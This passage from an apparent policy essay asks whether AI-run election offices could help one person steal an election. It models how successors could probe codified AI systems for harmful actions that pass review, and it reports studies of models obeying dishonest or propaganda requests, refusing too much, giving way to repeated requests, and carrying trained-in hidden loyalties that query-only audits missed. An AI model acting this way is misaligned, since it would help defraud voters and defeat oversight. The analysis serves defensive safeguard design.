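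| **Central issue:** the shared system also publishes and certifies the results | The central office, or one official who commands the system | Anyone with copies of the tapes, and auditors if the law requires an audit | The central staff, if any remain | Courts, if the central office obeys |

The number of accomplices falls sharply between the top and the bottom of the table. Consider a scheme to change a close statewide race by falsifying the totals of ten counties. Suppose that today three people in each county would have to take part, or 30 in all. If an AI assistant took over one of the three jobs, the scheme would need 20. In a shared system it might need an operator, a colleague who reviews changes and a supervisor. Under the earlier p^k model, the chance that everybody agrees looks like this:

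| Arrangement | People who must agree | If each is 90% likely to agree | If each is 50% likely to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's offices | 30 | 4% | 1 in a billion |
| Local AI assistants | 20 | 12% | 1 in a million |
| Shared system, with boards that check the tapes | 13 | 25% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Shared system, with boards that sign unchecked totals | 3 | 73% | 12.5% |
| Central issue, with one official and an obedient system | 1 | 90% | 50% |

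The 13 people in the third row are three central staff plus the one person in each county who would have to ignore the mismatch. The headcounts exclude board members who sign a false total in good faith. All the headcounts are assumptions, and people in the same office influence one another, so agreement is more likely than in the model, but the order of the rows is fairly reliable. Local assistants do little damage as long as officials keep making their own comparisons. A shared system does much more damage, especially if board members stop looking at the tapes.

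Poll tapes also don't record ballots that never reach a scanner. If the shared system wrongly rejected signatures on mail envelopes, each county's totals would still match its tapes, and only someone who looked at the envelopes could find the error.

If Georgia had computed and certified all results centrally, Brad Raffensperger could have issued the "recalculated" total that Trump suggested in their January 2021 call, and no certified county returns would have contradicted it. The paper ballots and the earlier hand count would still have exposed the total as false.

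If one office held all the power, a judge would have to issue only one order instead of dozens, which helps when the office is honest. If the office is dishonest, the judge may need information that only it has, such as the server logs that Kenya's electoral commission withheld in 2017.

A state could restore some of the human checks that automation removes. For military robots, Davidson and colleagues suggest that large orders should need approval from several officials, possibly with a court able to veto them. An election law could similarly require officials from rival parties to approve any manual change to a total. The approvers would need access to the underlying records, because their approval would add very little if they relied on the same AI system to tell them whether the change was justified.

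### Good procedures in the wrong hands

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models mathematically how an honest government can leave a dangerous tool to its successor. Because a language model's output is uncertain, an agency that wants to rely on it has to turn that output into repeatable decisions, with fixed thresholds, written reasons and logs. These features make mistakes and illegal orders easier to spot, but they also make the system predictable, so a later government can study what passes review and what the system flags. Peterson calls the boundary between the two the "alignment surface."

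The model has three stages:

1. Laws and long-term investments set the safeguards, such as limits on access, separate reviewers and quick appeals.
2. Under pressure to save time and money, the government decides how much work to automate and how far to standardize the rules, which Peterson calls codification.
3. A new government inherits the system. With some probability it is autocratic, and it then tries to weaken the limits on its power, either by openly breaking the rules or by finding harmful actions that pass review.

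The hidden route works by trial and error. Suppose the system has N points at which it makes decisions, and the ruler can try M versions of an action at each. Every try has a small chance c of both passing review and surviving long enough to matter. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − c)^(MN)

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for at least one refusal among many county boards, but here repetition helps the wrongdoer. If c is one in 1,000, a ruler who can make 20 tries at each of 10 decision points succeeds about 18 percent of the time. With 50 decision points, the figure is 63 percent. Limiting the ruler to two tries at each of the 50 points would cut it to about 10 percent.

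For his main results Peterson uses a simpler version, in which the chance of success is 1 − e^−(b + hxs). Here x is the scale of automation, s is the degree of codification from 0 to 1, b is the risk that exists without the system, and h is a number that better safeguards reduce. If the public will tolerate a chance of at most P, automation becomes dangerous once its scale exceeds

x = (−ln(1 − P) − b) / (hs)

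Peterson does not estimate these quantities from data. With invented values of P = 10 percent, b = 0.02, h = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the threshold is about 0.21, so the risk becomes unacceptable once the system handles about a fifth of official business. Safeguards that halved h would double the threshold.

Codification quickly makes open abuse harder, but each additional rule helps less, while hidden abuse keeps getting easier. Suppose s measures codification from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), open abuse succeeds with probability 0.5e^(−4s), hx is 0.4 and b is zero. The total risk is 50 percent with no codification, falls to about 23 percent when s is 0.43, and rises to 34 percent when codification is complete.

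Governments may automate past the safest point because staff cannot review every doubtful case, and as automation expands, they must send a narrower range of cases to a person. If North Carolina's pilot of signature-matching software had gone statewide, for example, busy county boards would soon have asked for a setting that flagged fewer ballots.

Peterson does not model vote counting. His argument fits decisions about which ballots to count much better than it fits adding up precinct totals, which leaves little room for interpretation. A new secretary of state who controlled a shared signature system could run envelopes from past elections through it at hundreds of settings, then choose one that rejected more ballots from his opponents' supporters and that he could justify on neutral grounds, such as preventing fraud. If a state had 500,000 mail ballots and the new setting raised rejections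 from 1 to 2 percent, officials would reject 5,000 more. If 60 percent of those came from one candidate's supporters and 40 percent from the other's, the margin would move by 1,000 votes, enough to have reversed Allison Riggs's win in North Carolina.

Without the system, someone attempting this would have to persuade many county boards to judge signatures more harshly, and some would refuse or talk to reporters. Peterson similarly notes that one dissenting official is less able to interrupt automated procedures. He grants that a leader may be able to exploit a weak or corrupt official, so human discretion is not always a safeguard.

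These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions that safeguards stay fixed while automation grows, that success at each decision point is independent, and that detailed rules leave plenty of gray area to exploit. Peterson acknowledges that if better rules shrink the gray area quickly enough, the danger from codification may disappear. This could happen in elections. A legislature could write the signature threshold into law, or require a person to look at every envelope before it is rejected, which would leave a successor much less gray area to search.

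Peterson expects the problem to be weaker where AI only gives advice, where few people can run trials, and where reviewers are independent of those who deploy the system. He also distinguishes standardization, which helps insiders, from record-keeping, which in his model can only reduce risk. An election office could apply this by publishing its logs, fixing its settings before ballots go out, and keeping political appointees away from the test environment. It should take these steps early, because Peterson finds that later governments may undo only part of an automated system. For example, a county that had dismissed its experienced signature reviewers could not rebuild the team in the month before an election.

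### Whether AI systems refuse

This would matter little if AI systems refused improper orders as reliably as officials did in 2020. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared people and machines in experiments where participants delegated tasks that rewarded cheating.

The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that participants asked for more cheating when they could set a broad goal or train the machine with examples instead of telling it what to do. This was true whether they chose to delegate or had to.

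*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the results, reports that machines were often more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. This difference was larger than the difference in what participants requested, as they did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. Explicit prohibitions aimed at the particular task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

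Trump's request to "find 11,780 votes" was a goal of this kind, because he named a result and left the method to someone else. An official who gave the same goal to an AI system might never have to describe the fraud, even to himself.

The experiments are only a rough guide to elections. Participants in a study risk little by cheating, while a clerk who falsifies returns risks prison and disgrace, so election officials would probably refuse more often than the human participants did. An election office would presumably also give its AI system much stricter instructions. But the finding on prohibitions suggests that a written rule may not be enough.

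*SysAdmin* (2026) gave seven leading models computer administration tasks and found that they sought power on their own in 1.82 percent of the tasks. That is reassuring about models acting on their own, but a person could steal an election using a model that merely follows instructions. When the researchers explicitly directed the models to seek power, the behavior was easy to detect.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) gives less reassuring evidence about obedience. It tested 17 models from eight companies on material from real propaganda operations linked to authoritarian states, and most helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the claims worse, while others complied but toned the claims down. A person who is reluctant to disobey might also do a bad job on purpose, but a softened article still spreads propaganda, and a vote total that is less false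 than requested can still give the election to the wrong candidate.

*HarmProfile* (2026) reproduces an answer in which one model, Minimax-M2.7, gave advice on overthrowing a government, though a single example doesn't show how common such answers are. *PowerBench* (2026) measures more systematically how much a model helps users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on the user's nationality or language, on whom the request would affect, and on whether the user is a person or another AI agent. A system that treated one party's requests more generously than the other's would be unfit for an election office, even if it refused most bad requests. *PowerBench* notes that developers' own policies already prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power.

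Models can also refuse too much. *Blind Refusal* (2026) finds that language models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd, or come from an illegitimate authority. The researchers excluded requests to forge documents from the test because they think a model is right to refuse those whatever the reason. An election office would need a system that refuses forgery but can accept an unusual lawful instruction, such as a court order to restore ballots that a state board had excluded. Refusing such an order would hold up valid votes, just as a canvasser's refusal to certify does.

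In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why it is not always safe for AI systems to do nothing. If 10 percent of a country's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction in a crisis, the 10 percent could be enough for a coup. He was talking about military force, but inaction before an election deadline has a similar effect. A system that stopped when it received conflicting orders would leave the result to whoever acted next.

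Refusals by people and AI systems also differ when somebody keeps asking. A clerk who refuses will remember the request and may report it. A plotter can put the same request to an AI system in a new session, with slightly different wording. If the system refuses 99 times in 100 and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one yes. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers log AI use and review it for suspicious patterns, which should expose someone who asks 100 times. This works only if the plotter cannot tamper with the log and someone else reviews it.

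### What automation could improve

Automation would take away county boards' power to block valid results. With thousands of boards, an occasional refusal to certify is almost certain, but a system that issued certificates automatically would produce none. It would also spare election workers the threats and hours of hostile testimony that come with a public vote on certification.

This benefit is real but smaller than it sounds, because most officials who refused to certify have been outvoted or given way within days, and takeover laws like Michigan's and Colorado's already deal with boards that hold out. A central system also creates a new kind of delay, because a fault on the day before a deadline could stop every county at once. Hadshar told Qureshi that safeguards can end up moving power from one group to another. Automatic certification would do this by taking a weak and visible power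 from local boards and giving a much stronger one to whoever runs the system.

Supporters of automation can also point out that certification is a ministerial duty, meaning the law leaves the official nothing to decide. A person's signature then adds only an opportunity to refuse, and a computer could sign just as well. This argument is largely right about the signature itself.

The argument does not extend to the canvass. Canvassers in Wayne County, Michigan, found Canton Township's missing ballots because they were still comparing records. A system that certified as soon as its own figures added up might have missed them, since incomplete totals can still add up. It would also have certified the 2018 result in North Carolina's 9th district, which included tampered mail ballots. Automatic certification would therefore need a person or court with the power to stop it, and the law would have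 to limit that power tightly so that it did not become another way to block valid results.

Judges and prosecutors can punish an official for a wrong certificate, but they have no useful way to punish a program. If a state automates the signature, it should also name an official who is legally responsible for the certificate.

A well-built AI system might, however, be better than people at refusing improper requests. It has no family to threaten and, unlike Aaron Van Langevelde in Michigan, no renomination to lose. Officials can also test it on thousands of them before an election, which nobody can do with county clerks. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems in government should follow the law, avoid serving partisan interests, and alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Companies would write these rules into the documents that describe how their models should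 behave, and into contracts that a government could not change on its own.

An AI system administering an election could provide valuable evidence by sending a copy of every suspicious instruction to both parties and a court, without risking anything. The computer operators who walked out of the Philippine count in 1986 had to go into hiding, and many people in their position would have stayed quiet.

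There are three serious difficulties. One is that the law itself may be in dispute. In Griffin's challenge in North Carolina, the state board, the state courts and a federal judge disagreed about which ballots to count. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to handle ambiguous rules and find a danger in each:

- The AI system could follow the intent of whoever wrote the rules, but this gives the writers enormous power, because nobody else can be sure what they meant.
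- It could follow a court or committee, but a captured court could then order anything. A system built to obey Venezuela's Supreme Court would have certified Maduro in 2024.
- It could interpret the text itself, but it might act on a loophole that no human official would take seriously.

They tentatively suggest that AI systems could predict what a court would say if its members were acting in good faith, though they admit this is hard to define. They more confidently recommend heavy testing on strange and controversial cases. In elections, it would be safer for the system to stop and call in officials from both parties whenever two authorities disagreed, with a judge available to settle the matter before the deadline.

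A second difficulty is that an AI system may know only what people tell it. An operator could falsely report that 2,000 ballots were a duplicate batch and ask the system to remove them, which would be lawful if the report were true. A poll worker could check the box in the storage room, but the system would need a trustworthy person to check for it.

The remaining difficulty is a hidden loyalty built into the system. The system might pass every ordinary test and then act on that loyalty when it mattered most. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. An election office that rented AI over the internet would usually be able only to query it, too. Officials could at least record a digital fingerprint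 of the approved model and check it before each election, which would show whether anyone had replaced or altered the model since its approval, but not whether it already had a hidden loyalty.

Using several suppliers would offer some protection. Davidson and colleagues recommend it for military AI so that no single company could subvert the whole force, and the same reasoning applies to vote counts. If three independent systems each had a 20 percent chance of going along with a false result, the chance that all three would do so would be 0.8 percent. If all three companies had built their products on the same underlying model, that chance could be close to 20 percent. Davidson and colleagues give a similar warning about military suppliers. Relying on copies of one model would be even worse, since a thousand of them may all make the same decision.

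Using three systems would also produce more false alarms. If each independently raised a false alarm in 5 percent of elections, at least one would do so in about 14 percent. State law should treat an alarm as a reason to count the paper ballots by hand, because a rule that froze certification would let anyone who could trigger an alarm delay a valid result.

The last reply is that paper ballots would survive. If voters still marked them and people still audited them, a false total from a central computer would contradict evidence the computer could not change. This is the strongest reply, because a random audit brings back many of the people whom automation removed. Suppose the system reported the wrong winner by 2 percent and auditors compared 300 random ballots with its records. They should find about three or more misread ballots. To hide these, a plotter would need help from the pairs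 of auditors who drew them, and he could not know which pairs those were until officials rolled dice to choose the ballots. In a state with 60 counties, he would have to recruit nearly all the pairs in advance, or more than 100 people, half of them from the other party. Under the earlier model, he would have almost no chance of doing so, even if the auditors were unusually pliable.

The protection disappears if the same office controls an AI system that reads the audited ballots. The audit would also miss mail ballots that the system wrongly rejected, unless people checked a sample of the rejected envelopes. The audit must finish before certification. An automated office could publish totals and issue certificates on election night, before auditors had opened a box of ballots, so a state that issued certificates centrally would need a law forbidding the system to certify until auditors from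 both parties had signed their findings.
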